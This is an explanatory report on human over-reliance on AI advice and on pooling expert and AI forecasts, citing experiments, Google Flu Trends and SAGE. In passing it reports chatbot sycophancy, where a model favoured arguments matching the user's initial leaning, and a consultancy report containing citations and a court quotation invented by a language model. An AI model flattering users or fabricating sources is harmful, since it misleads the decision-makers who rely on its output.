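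Search results with selected quotations worked best. Where the AI fact-checker's verdict was right, this evidence raised the workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% without showing them the verdict. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was not clearly different with the evidence (64.0%) than without it (61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong the workers did worse than with no help. Overall, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

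The advantage of showing evidence did not last. With practice, the workers' unaided accuracy over the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, the evidence no longer made a clear difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the full output, with verdict and confidence, made the workers less accurate. An agency's experts may be this practised from the start, so the agency should test the display on them rather than rely on results from beginners.

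Evidence also has to be easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 online workers an AI's verdict on a claim, with two source documents that opened on the same page. Whether the AI was right or wrong, participants most often named the documents as the most useful information. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, the sources were links to other websites, and people opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

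A fluent explanation is a poor substitute for sources. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations led people to follow the AI more often, mostly when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate.

Forecasting differs from fact-checking in one important way. A document can settle whether a sentence is true, but none can settle whether a ceasefire will hold until June. An expert who sees only evidence still has to turn it into a probability, and the AI may be better at that step. The best display therefore depends on what the expert lacks:

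- If the experts know the subject and forecast about as well as the AI, they should see its evidence but not its estimate. Staff can store the estimate, score it later and combine it with the experts' forecasts by a fixed rule.
- If the quantity is unfamiliar, the experts should also see a base rate or a range of past values. This gives them the right order of magnitude, which may be much of what participants gained in the 2023 trial.
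- If the experts must see the estimate, for example because they have to explain to a minister why they disagree with it, they should record their own forecast and read the evidence first.

Experts who record a forecast first may then look for support for it, as Ming's Validators did with their guesses. To reduce this risk, experts can ask the AI for the best evidence against their forecast instead of asking whether the forecast is right. Nobody has yet shown that this would have helped the Validators, but it takes little effort to try.

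An AI adviser suits questions that are few and important enough to deserve an expert's time, and on which the expert has knowledge the AI lacks. It is poorly suited to hundreds of routine questions on which the AI is clearly more accurate, because experts will often make its forecasts worse. Jain and colleagues divided such a workload by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and giving the other sentences to several workers, who saw the evidence and decided by majority. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This worked because the AI was less accurate when it was less confident, which an agency would have to confirm on its own questions.

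## Over-reliance on AI advice: how to detect and reduce it

Over-reliance on AI means following wrong advice when the expert's own judgement, or a check worth the effort, would have given a better answer. Experts will sometimes follow wrong advice without over-relying on the AI. For example, if an AI is right nine times out of ten and nobody can tell in advance which answer is wrong, the best policy is to accept all ten.

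Over-reliance on AI advice can come from an organisation's own procedures as well as from automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of AI advice to soldiers, points out that standing procedures may require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who obeys such a procedure relies too much on the system but has no bias to correct.

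### Errors of commission and omission

A person who acts on wrong advice makes an error of commission. For example, an analyst might accept an AI's low estimate of famine risk without noticing that the AI used last year's harvest report. A person who fails to act because the system raised no alert makes an error of omission. For example, an AI's weekly list of ten districts to watch might leave out an eleventh where the clinics have stopped reporting, and nobody checks that district because nothing on the list prompts them to.

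The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that both omission and commission errors occurred with older automation, in aviation and in monitoring tasks. Experiments with AI advisers provide much more evidence about commission errors, because they usually give people advice on every case. To find omission errors, an agency has to check cases the AI did not flag.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. The reverse happened in 2003, when faults in the Patriot missile's identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias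 Curve*, note that the organisation's established practice was to default to the automated settings. A rule of always favouring either the person or the machine would have prevented only one of these disasters.

### How to measure over-reliance

The key measure of over-reliance is how accurate people with AI advice are on cases where the AI is wrong, compared with unaided people on the same cases. The unaided group is essential because these are often hard cases that people would also have got wrong alone.

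The experiment by Xu and colleagues with GPT-5-mini shows why. On the questions where the AI was least confident, they gave 46 people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People adopted the AI's suggestion in 77% of cases when the AI was right and in 61% when it was wrong. The second figure looks alarming, but their accuracy tells a milder story:

| | Unaided people | People with the AI's suggestions |
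|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

When the AI's main answer was wrong, people given its suggestions still did slightly better than people without them, though the difference could be due to chance. One likely reason is that the AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct. In these cases where the main answer was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected one. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because the suggestions clearly helped only when the AI was right. By the stricter test, though, they did not show that the AI did harm.

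The two rows also determine the overall effect:

Change in accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × change there) + (share where it is wrong × change there)

The AI was right on 38% of the questions, so the overall change was 0.38 × 17.4 + 0.62 × 5.3, or about 9.9 percentage points. If the change on the questions it got wrong had been negative, the overall change could have been positive or negative, depending on how often the AI was wrong.

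A second useful measure is how much more often people follow right advice than wrong advice. Someone who could not tell the two apart would follow both equally often. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 16 percentage points.

The gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice helps to distinguish better judgement from a general change in trust. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how much detail to show with AI advice, the AI was right 75% of the time. With the simplest display, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With the most detailed display, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. The gap hardly changed, from 11.6 percentage points to 12.8, so the extra detail seems to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

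That was still an improvement here. Out of 100 cases, people with the richest display followed about seven more pieces of right advice and two more of wrong advice than people with the simplest display. An agency that counted only the wrong advice that people followed would have chosen the simplest display and lost more correct answers than it gained. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the simplest display would have been the better choice.

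The number of overrides can be a misleading sign of care. In the same experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those trials.

Surveys of trust are no substitute for measuring how much people rely on AI advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.

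Over-reliance is harder to detect in probability forecasts, since a forecast of 80% is not wrong just because the event doesn't happen. Suppose an analyst thinks an event has a 40% chance of happening, sees the AI's forecast of 80% and submits 70%. If the event doesn't happen, the change worsens the analyst's Brier score from 0.16 to 0.49, which looks like over-reliance. But if the AI is well calibrated and such events happen 80% of the time, a forecast of 70% scores 0.17 on average and a forecast of 40% scores 0.32, so the analyst was right to follow the AI. Staff should therefore compare average scores over many questions, or study cases where the AI made an identifiable mistake, such as using an out-of-date report.

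### Experiments in which the AI is wrong

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so the language model was almost always wrong.

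In the second of the paper's four studies, people without AI were right 28% of the time, and people who could consult it were right 10% of the time. Average confidence rose from about 30 without AI to 76 with it. When no money was at stake, 17% to 44% of answers were "I don't know" without AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 6% with it. The effect was just as large when the advice appeared automatically.

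These figures are weak evidence of how often AI misleads people in practice, because the researchers chose questions that their model would get wrong. Some stronger models of 2026 answered most of them correctly. Participants may also have cared little about the colour of a uniform. An agency should worry more that its analysts will stop saying "I don't know". When an analyst reports that the evidence is too thin, someone may telephone the district, but a fluent answer from an AI removes that reason to call. Staff can compare how often analysts say they cannot judge before and after the AI is introduced. If that number falls sharply while accuracy stays the same, the analysts have probably become overconfident.

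In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, a wrong verdict from a much better AI, shown with its reasoning, also made workers less accurate. The display carried warnings in several places that the evidence could mislead and the rating could be incorrect, so a general warning is evidently not enough.

### Soldiers, police officers and civil servants

A few experiments have tested decisions closer to those governments make. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

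People with middling knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that this middle group knows enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. However, the study's main outcome counted all switches, including those to the right answer, so it measures willingness to follow AI rather than over-reliance. People who had done badly in practice rounds also switched more often, which is sensible if they knew they were bad at the task.

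Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and measured accuracy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public.

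The researchers think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. This is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice rounds against the public's 52%, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The analysis adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but could not adjust for every other difference between the groups. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing, which suggests good judgement. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

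Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make under-reliance by far the bigger problem. That figure is probably much too high. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer in such a round has not rejected any advice.

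Neither group treated AI very differently from a human analyst. Research on public administration has found the same. In the Netherlands, researchers asked people to assess teachers and gave them a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They followed predictions of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Another experiment, conducted with civil servants soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, also found no automation bias, and it found no effect of stereotypes.

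In these experiments, "no automation bias" means only that people did not defer to a machine more than to a person. They could still have deferred too much to both.

Professionals may also accept advice selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to patrol. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. Such officers can catch a faulty recommendation that conflicts with their experience, but they are unlikely to notice one that repeats their own mistake, and a sound recommendation will not correct their prejudices. An agency reviewing its errors should therefore include cases in which the expert and the AI agreed from the start.

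### Google Flu Trends and the invented references

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from the number of people searching for related terms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted visits to doctors, but its figures came out about two weeks late. Google's estimates were nearly immediate, and at first they matched the CDC's well.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, explains what went wrong with Google's flu estimates. Google had chosen the search terms by testing millions of them against a small number of past flu figures, so some terms fitted by chance. A search can track flu just because both are common in winter, and the developers had to remove terms about high-school basketball that did so. The system then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Google revised it, but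 from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

Anyone who relied on Flu Trends alone would have made an error of omission in 2009 and errors of commission later. Health agencies still had their own counts, so the damage was probably limited. Comparing Flu Trends with a simple projection from the CDC's older figures would have exposed the problem. Lazer and colleagues found that the projection was more accurate than Google's estimates, and that combining the two sources was better than using either alone. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

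The second case involves a language model. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist. The report also cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, the Associated Press reported in October 2025. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version disclosing that the firm had used a language model.

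The department said that the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. That may be true, but a reader who finds an invented source has good reason to doubt the rest. Rudge spotted the problem from his knowledge of the subject alone, but the firm and the department could have found it by looking up the references, which takes about a minute each.

Experiments are a poor guide to over-reliance on AI in long reports. As *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out, most research on over-reliance has used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. A long report contains hundreds of small claims, and a reviewer may approve it without considering most of them. An agency should require someone to open every source cited for an important claim and confirm that the source exists and supports the claim.

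### Recording one's own estimate first

The simplest remedy is to withhold the AI's advice until the expert has written down a forecast. This also lets the agency calculate the weight of advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulation by chatbots, reports that in earlier research on one-off decisions, measures of this kind reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did.

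People who give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice may stick to it too firmly, as clinicians seem to have done in the four medical studies where the AI was the most accurate. No comparable group saw the AI's diagnosis first, so the clinicians might have rejected as much good advice anyway. Still, the studies suggest that asking experts to answer first works best when they are about as accurate as the AI. When the AI is much more accurate, many of the first answers they stick to will be wrong.

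It also takes time, since the expert has to make the whole forecast before getting any help. That is reasonable for a famine declaration but wasteful for hundreds of routine price forecasts.

Experts should record their estimates on a separate form rather than type them into the chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, including stock-market forecasts and questions of public policy. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. An expert who tells the AI "I think 40%" and asks for its view may therefore get an argument for 40%.

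### Pauses, prompts and rewards

Designers can also reduce over-reliance by slowing people down. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), including a delay before the AI's recommendation appeared and a button that people had to press to see it. Participants who used these designs followed wrong recommendations less often than those who received a recommendation with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. An agency that adopts such designs should expect staff to look for ways around them.

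The results have not held everywhere. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three measures meant to force people to think failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy mental effort. This task resembles political forecasting more than most laboratory tasks do. The evidence is ambiguous and a moment's extra thought does not reveal the answer, so a pause can help only if people have something useful to do during it.

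The wording of a prompt given to reviewers may affect how often they miss an AI's errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people review plans and drafts from an AI, some of which contained errors. Participants with a prompt about the plan's assumptions overlooked errors least often, and those with a "what if" prompt did so most often. The other differences could be due to chance. Asking "which assumption would change this forecast most, and is it still true?" gives a reviewer something more specific to check than an open invitation to imagine alternatives. The study also counted how often people unnecessarily corrected sound work, which an agency should measure too.

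Rewards for accuracy reduce over-reliance slightly. In some of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. In the second study, this raised accuracy among people with access to AI from 10% to 17%. They also asked for advice slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. People with the same rewards but no AI were right 33% of the time, so the rewards closed less than a third of the gap. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiment could not measure how often such rewards would lead people to ignore good advice.

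### Evidence, explanations and confidence

Jain and colleagues' comparison of displays helps to identify which parts of an AI's output cause the trouble. The table shows how workers with each display did against workers who had no help:

| Display | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better | No clear change |
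| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing people only the AI's verdict did less harm than adding its reasoning and a confidence figure, although the verdict alone still came close to a clear loss. A bare verdict gives people no reason to abandon a well-founded view, while the added reasoning and confidence figure make the verdict more persuasive whether or not it is correct.

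Showing workers two opposing arguments prevented over-reliance but also removed the benefit of good advice. The workers may have been unable to choose between the arguments, or may have ignored both.

Workers with the evidence took about four minutes to judge each sentence. When Jain and colleagues used a majority vote, about six workers judged each sentence, so one decision took around 26 minutes of labour. This was feasible because they sent only the least certain sentences to people.

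Explanations are useful when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they examined individual questions. Suggestions helped people search a long text by telling them what to look for, which they could then confirm. On tedious puzzles, people used suggestions to skip the careful work.

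An argument for a 60% chance of a coup is hard to check in this way, because a reader can verify its facts but not the step from those facts to the number. The AI should therefore link each factual claim to the exact passage or figure, and state the base rate and the list of past cases separately. An expert can then check within minutes, for example, whether the army chief resigned and whether the past cases are comparable.

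Confidence figures help only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. On Xu and colleagues' questions about deception, they did this no better than chance. Statistical correction cannot repair such figures, because they contain no information about which answers are right. Before staff display confidence figures, they should check on past questions that accuracy rises with confidence. If it does not, they can show the AI's record on similar questions instead. The West Point cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained people may use such a record well.

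### Planted errors

Organisations can test for over-reliance by planting errors in the AI's advice. Airport security services do something similar when they use software to insert the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a harmless bag, to see whether the screener notices.

Without such tests, users' attention is likely to fade. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. As AI advisers improve, their users will see fewer real mistakes and may become worse at noticing them. Planted errors can be used to measure how often forecasters miss mistakes, but it is not yet known whether they would keep forecasters alert.

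A relief agency could run the test in four steps.

1. Staff prepare 40 past cases from the agency's own work, with an AI report on each. They leave 20 reports sound and put one realistic mistake into each of the others, such as an old harvest figure, data from the wrong district or a source that does not exist. In some, they remove an alert that the AI should have raised, in order to test for omissions.

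2. They divide the analysts at random. One group receives the AI reports and the underlying documents, and the other receives only the documents. All of them know that the exercise is a test, but not which reports are faulty.

3. Each analyst answers a question that has a definite answer, such as whether a district met the criteria for emergency aid, and may also say "I can't tell".

4. Staff compare the two groups separately on the sound and faulty reports, and record how long each analyst took.

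If the analysts with AI do worse than those without it on the faulty reports, they are relying on it too much. If they do no better on the sound reports, they are ignoring good advice or the advice isn't useful. Staff can then repeat the test with a remedy, such as hiding the verdict, and see whether it reduces over-reliance while the analysts with AI still do better on the sound reports.

With ten analysts in each group, the 20 faulty cases produce 200 judgements per group, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The margin is somewhat larger in practice because each analyst's judgements are correlated. The test can therefore detect only a serious problem. At ten minutes a case it takes each analyst almost seven hours, so an agency might run it once a year and whenever it adopts a new AI system. The organisers must keep the faulty reports out of the files that staff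 use for real decisions, and should reveal every planted error on the day of the test.

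## Pooling independent human and AI forecasts

In pooling, the experts and the AI forecast the same question separately, and a rule fixed in advance combines their probabilities. Because the experts never see the AI's forecast, they can't rely on it too much. The agency decides how much to trust the AI when it chooses the rule, instead of leaving the experts to decide on every question.

Staff send the experts and the AI the same question and file of evidence, including any reports from local officers. They may share facts with each other but not probabilities. Each submits a forecast by the same deadline, and staff share none of the forecasts until all are in. Staff keep the separate forecasts as well as the pooled one so they can check the pooling rule later.

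### Rules that need no past data

The simplest rule is the average. Suppose the epidemiologists put the chance that cholera cases in Oruma will exceed 10,000 at 60%, and the AI puts it at 90%. The average is 75%. Its squared error always equals

average of the two squared errors − (gap between the forecasts)² / 4

If cases exceed 10,000, the two squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The two forecasts differ by 0.3, so the pooled forecast scores 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625. Because the subtracted term is never negative, the simple average can't do worse than the expected result of picking one of the two forecasts at random.

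The agency also has to decide whether to count each expert's forecast separately or treat their average as one forecast. Suppose three epidemiologists forecast 50%, 60% and 70%, and the AI's forecast is 90%. Averaging all four gives 67.5%, because the AI gets only a quarter of the weight. Averaging the epidemiologists first and then averaging the result with the AI's forecast gives 75%. Without a rule, the AI's influence depends on how many people answer each week.

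The second rule averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it will not happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that figure. For forecasts a and b, the pooled probability p satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = ½ log(a / (1 − a)) + ½ log(b / (1 − b))

In the cholera example, 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and 90% to odds of 9. Averaging the logarithms is the same as taking the square root of the product, √(1.5 × 9) ≈ 3.67, and odds of 3.67 correspond to about 79%. The result is closer to the AI's forecast because averaging log-odds gives more influence to whichever forecast is nearer to certainty. That helps if the confidence is justified. If cases stay below 10,000, the log-odds average scores about 0.62, worse than the 0.585 expected from picking one of the two forecasts at random.

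The two rules differ most on rare disasters. If an expert gives a famine a 20% chance and the AI gives it 1%, the simple average is 10.5% and the log-odds average is about 5%. A relief agency may prefer the simple average, since the expert may have heard something the AI has not. Under the log-odds rule, a single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0% regardless of the others, so the agency should keep forecasts within a range such as 1% to 99%.

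Some forecasters also multiply the average log-odds by a number d greater than 1, which moves the pooled forecast away from 50%. They do this because two people with separate evidence should be more confident together than either is alone. In the earlier example, where an analyst and an AI both forecast 70%, d should be 1 if they used the same evidence and 2 if their evidence was entirely separate. When Alur and colleagues combined ten runs of their AI, a simple average scored 0.1140 and a log-odds average with d = √3 scored 0.1085. Applying the same correction to the simple average gave 0.1076, so the correction mattered more than the kind of average.

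It is harder to know how much the evidence behind the forecasts overlaps when they come from people and an AI. In the cholera example, d = √3 would raise 79% to just over 90%, which is higher than either forecast. An agency should leave d at 1 until its own record shows that its pooled forecasts are too cautious.

### SAGE and the problem of starting without a record

Giving better forecasters more weight requires some evidence of who is better. SAGE, the platform built for the US Hybrid Forecasting Competition of 2019, had little such evidence at first because few questions had resolved. Its designers had to choose weights partly by judgement and partly by testing them on old questions.

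Benjamin and colleagues describe how SAGE first pooled the human forecasts. It kept the most recent 40% of forecasts on each question and gave less weight to the older ones among them. It gave more weight to people who had good records, revised their forecasts often in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with sources and figures. The most accurate version then added a statistical model's forecast, giving it as much weight as eight people of average skill on questions with a data series and as much as four on other questions.

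Giving the model the same weight as eight people makes it most influential when there are few human forecasters. If three people average 60% and the model's forecast is 90%, the pooled forecast is (3 × 60 + 8 × 90)/11, or about 82%. If 40 people average 60%, the pooled forecast is 65%.

The best version of SAGE scored 0.3065, about 10% lower than the 0.3398 scored by the best version of a control system without models. These scores use the 0-to-2 scale, and many of the questions had more than two possible answers. The models seem to have contributed little of the gain directly. Applying SAGE's method of pooling human forecasts to the control group's forecasts recovered about 31% of the difference. Adding the forecasts of SAGE's own participants brought this to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts supplied the rest.

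That breakdown may understate the models' contribution, since some of SAGE's participants had seen the models' forecasts. On the questions that the strongest model covered, pooled forecasts from people who could see model forecasts scored 6% better than pooled forecasts from people who couldn't. Adding the models to the pool improved scores by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically clear on its own. SAGE also used the control group's 538 forecasters as well as its own 547, so part of its lead may have come from having twice as many people.

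The models were more useful when the team removed human forecasters at random to imitate a system with too many questions for its staff. Accuracy fell with fewer people, but it fell less when the pool included the models. A health ministry is probably closer to this situation than to having dozens of volunteers on a question.

SAGE's simple rules generally beat its elaborate ones, which needed more resolved questions than the competition could provide. Its models were about as accurate as people on average, but made a few terrible forecasts, mostly because of faulty data. The team concluded that it should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully.

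### Learning weights from past questions

Once enough questions have resolved, an agency can calculate weights from the record. Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast. The existing forecast was a price from the prediction markets Polymarket and Manifold for 2,941 questions, a crowd forecast for 1,513, and a statistical model's forecast for 520. None of the human forecasts came from an individual expert. Four language models forecast every question without seeing the existing figure.

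The method works as follows for each new question:

1. It takes only the questions whose outcomes were known by the date of the new forecast.
2. It finds the weights that would have given the lowest Brier score across all of them, with a small penalty on large weights. The weights add up to one, but some can be negative, which moves the pool away from that forecaster.
3. It finds a second set of weights using only questions from the same source, such as Manifold.
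4. It blends the two sets. If n questions from that source have resolved, the source's own weights count for n/(n + 50) of the blend.
5. It corrects the pooled probability for past miscalibration. If earlier pooled forecasts of 70% came true only 60% of the time, it lowers the new one.

The fourth step, shrinkage, keeps a few cases from influencing the weight too much. Suppose the best weight on an AI is 0.4 over all of an agency's questions but 0.7 over its 25 resolved famine questions. The famine record counts for 25/(25 + 50), or a third, so the weight for the next famine question is 0.4 + 0.3/3 = 0.5. With 450 resolved famine questions, it would be 0.67. Until 150 questions of all kinds have resolved, the method returns the existing forecast without pooling.

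| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single language model | 0.0946 |
| Best pool of language models only | 0.0873 |
| Existing forecast, corrected for miscalibration | 0.0757 |
| Pool with the same weights for every source | 0.0743 |
| Pool with weights blended by source | 0.0732 |

The best language model was 24.94% worse than the existing forecast, but the pool was 3.35% better than that forecast (margin of error 1.80% to 4.90%). This is the clearest demonstration so far that a weaker forecaster can improve a pool. Tiwari and colleagues also tried more complicated methods, including machine learning that adjusted the weights for each question, but found no clear further improvement.

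The gain from adding the models was clear for Manifold, for both forecasting crowds and for US economic statistics, but close to zero for Polymarket and share prices. The four models together received an average weight of 0.20 on the markets and crowds with the fewest participants, and 0.03 on those with the most. A large crowd's forecast probably already reflects most of the information in a language model's forecast. An agency with three experts on a question is more like the small crowds, though the study did not test groups that small.

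Tiwari and colleagues then repeated the forecasts after showing the models the existing figure. The models' average score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, but they became less useful to the pool. The improvement available from giving them the best weight fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. (This is a simpler measure than the 3.35%, which the researchers did not recalculate.) The models' forecasts had moved towards the figure, and the average gap between the two shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 7.2. An agency that judged its AI only by the AI's own score would have concluded that showing it the other forecast helped.

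The four models were fairly small open models from OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama families, and they could not search for news. A current AI forecaster knows much more, so it might add more to a pool, but it might also add less because it would read the same news as the human forecasters. The researchers generated all the forecasts after the events, using questions dated at least a month after each model's training cutoff. On 1,173 later questions from 2026, the gain was about the same size, but the margin of error included zero.

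Alur and colleagues combined market prices with forecasts from a stronger AI that could search. They took 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology from spring 2025 and posed each question at five dates, for a total of 1,610 forecasts. The market prices scored 0.111 and the AI scored 0.126, where lower is better. The best combination gave the AI about a third of the weight and scored 0.106.

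On 76 easier questions from ForecastBench, pooling did not help. The combination scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone (0.075), while the market scored 0.097. With so few questions, the estimated weight on the AI could have been anywhere from 42% to 100%. The AI had probably already taken the market price into account, so adding it again could not contribute much. The AI's score matches that of a version given the price, while a version without it scored 0.085.

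### Pooled forecasts of COVID-19

Epidemic forecasters usually predict a range of possible case numbers, giving a set of values such as a middle estimate and a figure that cases have only a 5% chance of exceeding. The pool averages the middle estimates, then the upper figures, and so on. Researchers score the result with the weighted interval score, which penalises ranges that miss the true number or are too wide, so lower scores are better.

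People and models seem to be good at forecasting different things. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, asked researchers and volunteers for weekly forecasts from October 2020 to March 2021. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd scored 11% better than a combination of computer models on cases, but 26% worse on deaths. A plausible explanation is that cases depend on how people behave and what governments do next, while deaths largely follow from cases a few weeks earlier, so a model can calculate them. The crowd was small, with a median of six people per forecast.

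McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, pooled human forecasts with those of 46 computer models. In six monthly rounds from January to June 2021, 68 members of Metaculus and 323 members of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, forecast weekly US COVID-19 cases and deaths. Adding their forecasts to the pool of models generally improved the case forecasts but did not reliably improve the death forecasts.

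Most of the work went into filling in missing forecasts. The average person had skipped 71% of the forecasts by the deadline, compared with 34% for the average model, and forecasters can't be weighted by their track record when they barely have one. McAndrew and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the missing forecasts, such as using the median of the forecasts others had submitted. Whether learned weights beat equal weights depended partly on which method they used. For forecasts of cases, the two kinds of weights often did about equally well.

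Six rounds are too few to support firm conclusions, and US cases and deaths were mostly falling at the time. Because missing answers make weights harder to learn, an agency that wants to learn weights for its own experts will find a small panel that answers every question easier to use than a large one that answers only some.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Sometimes an agency needs a yes-or-no answer, for example on whether a district meets the criteria for emergency aid. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a rule for such questions that needs no record of past ones. One person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers independently, and that answer is final. This is in effect a majority vote among two people and an AI that stops once two agree.

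Let p be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the AI is right, and assume that their errors are independent. The result is then correct with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)m

The first term covers cases where both people would be right, so the AI's answer makes no difference. The second covers cases where only one would be right, so the answer that the AI agrees with wins. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, the tree is right 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.75 = 80.5% of the time. For a majority of three people, the third person's 0.70 replaces the AI's 0.75, which gives 78.4%.

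The tree also requires fewer human judgements. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 40% of cases, so the tree requires 1.4 human judgements per case on average. A majority vote of three people requires 2.42, even if the third person answers only when the first two disagree.

Agreement also helps show how reliable a decision is. When the first person and the AI agree, they are right 87.5% of the time, while the second person is right in only 70% of the disputed cases, so the agency can mark disputed decisions as less certain. The weakness of this method is that in 7.5% of all cases the first person and the AI are both wrong, and nobody else reviews the decision.

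If errors are independent, the tree in this example beats the AI alone unless the AI is right more than about 84% of the time. Correlated errors can remove nearly all of that advantage. Berger and colleagues model this correlation by assuming that a forecaster sometimes repeats the first person's answer. If the second person does so 40% of the time and the AI 20% of the time, with everyone's overall accuracy unchanged, the tree's accuracy falls from 80.5% to 75.3%. That is barely better than the AI's 75%, but still above the 73.0% for three people who are equally prone to repeat one another.

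The real data resemble this less favourable case. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six existing sets of human and AI judgements, on skin cancer (two sets), faked videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts (two sets). In all six, the tree was less accurate than the AI alone but more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the vote.

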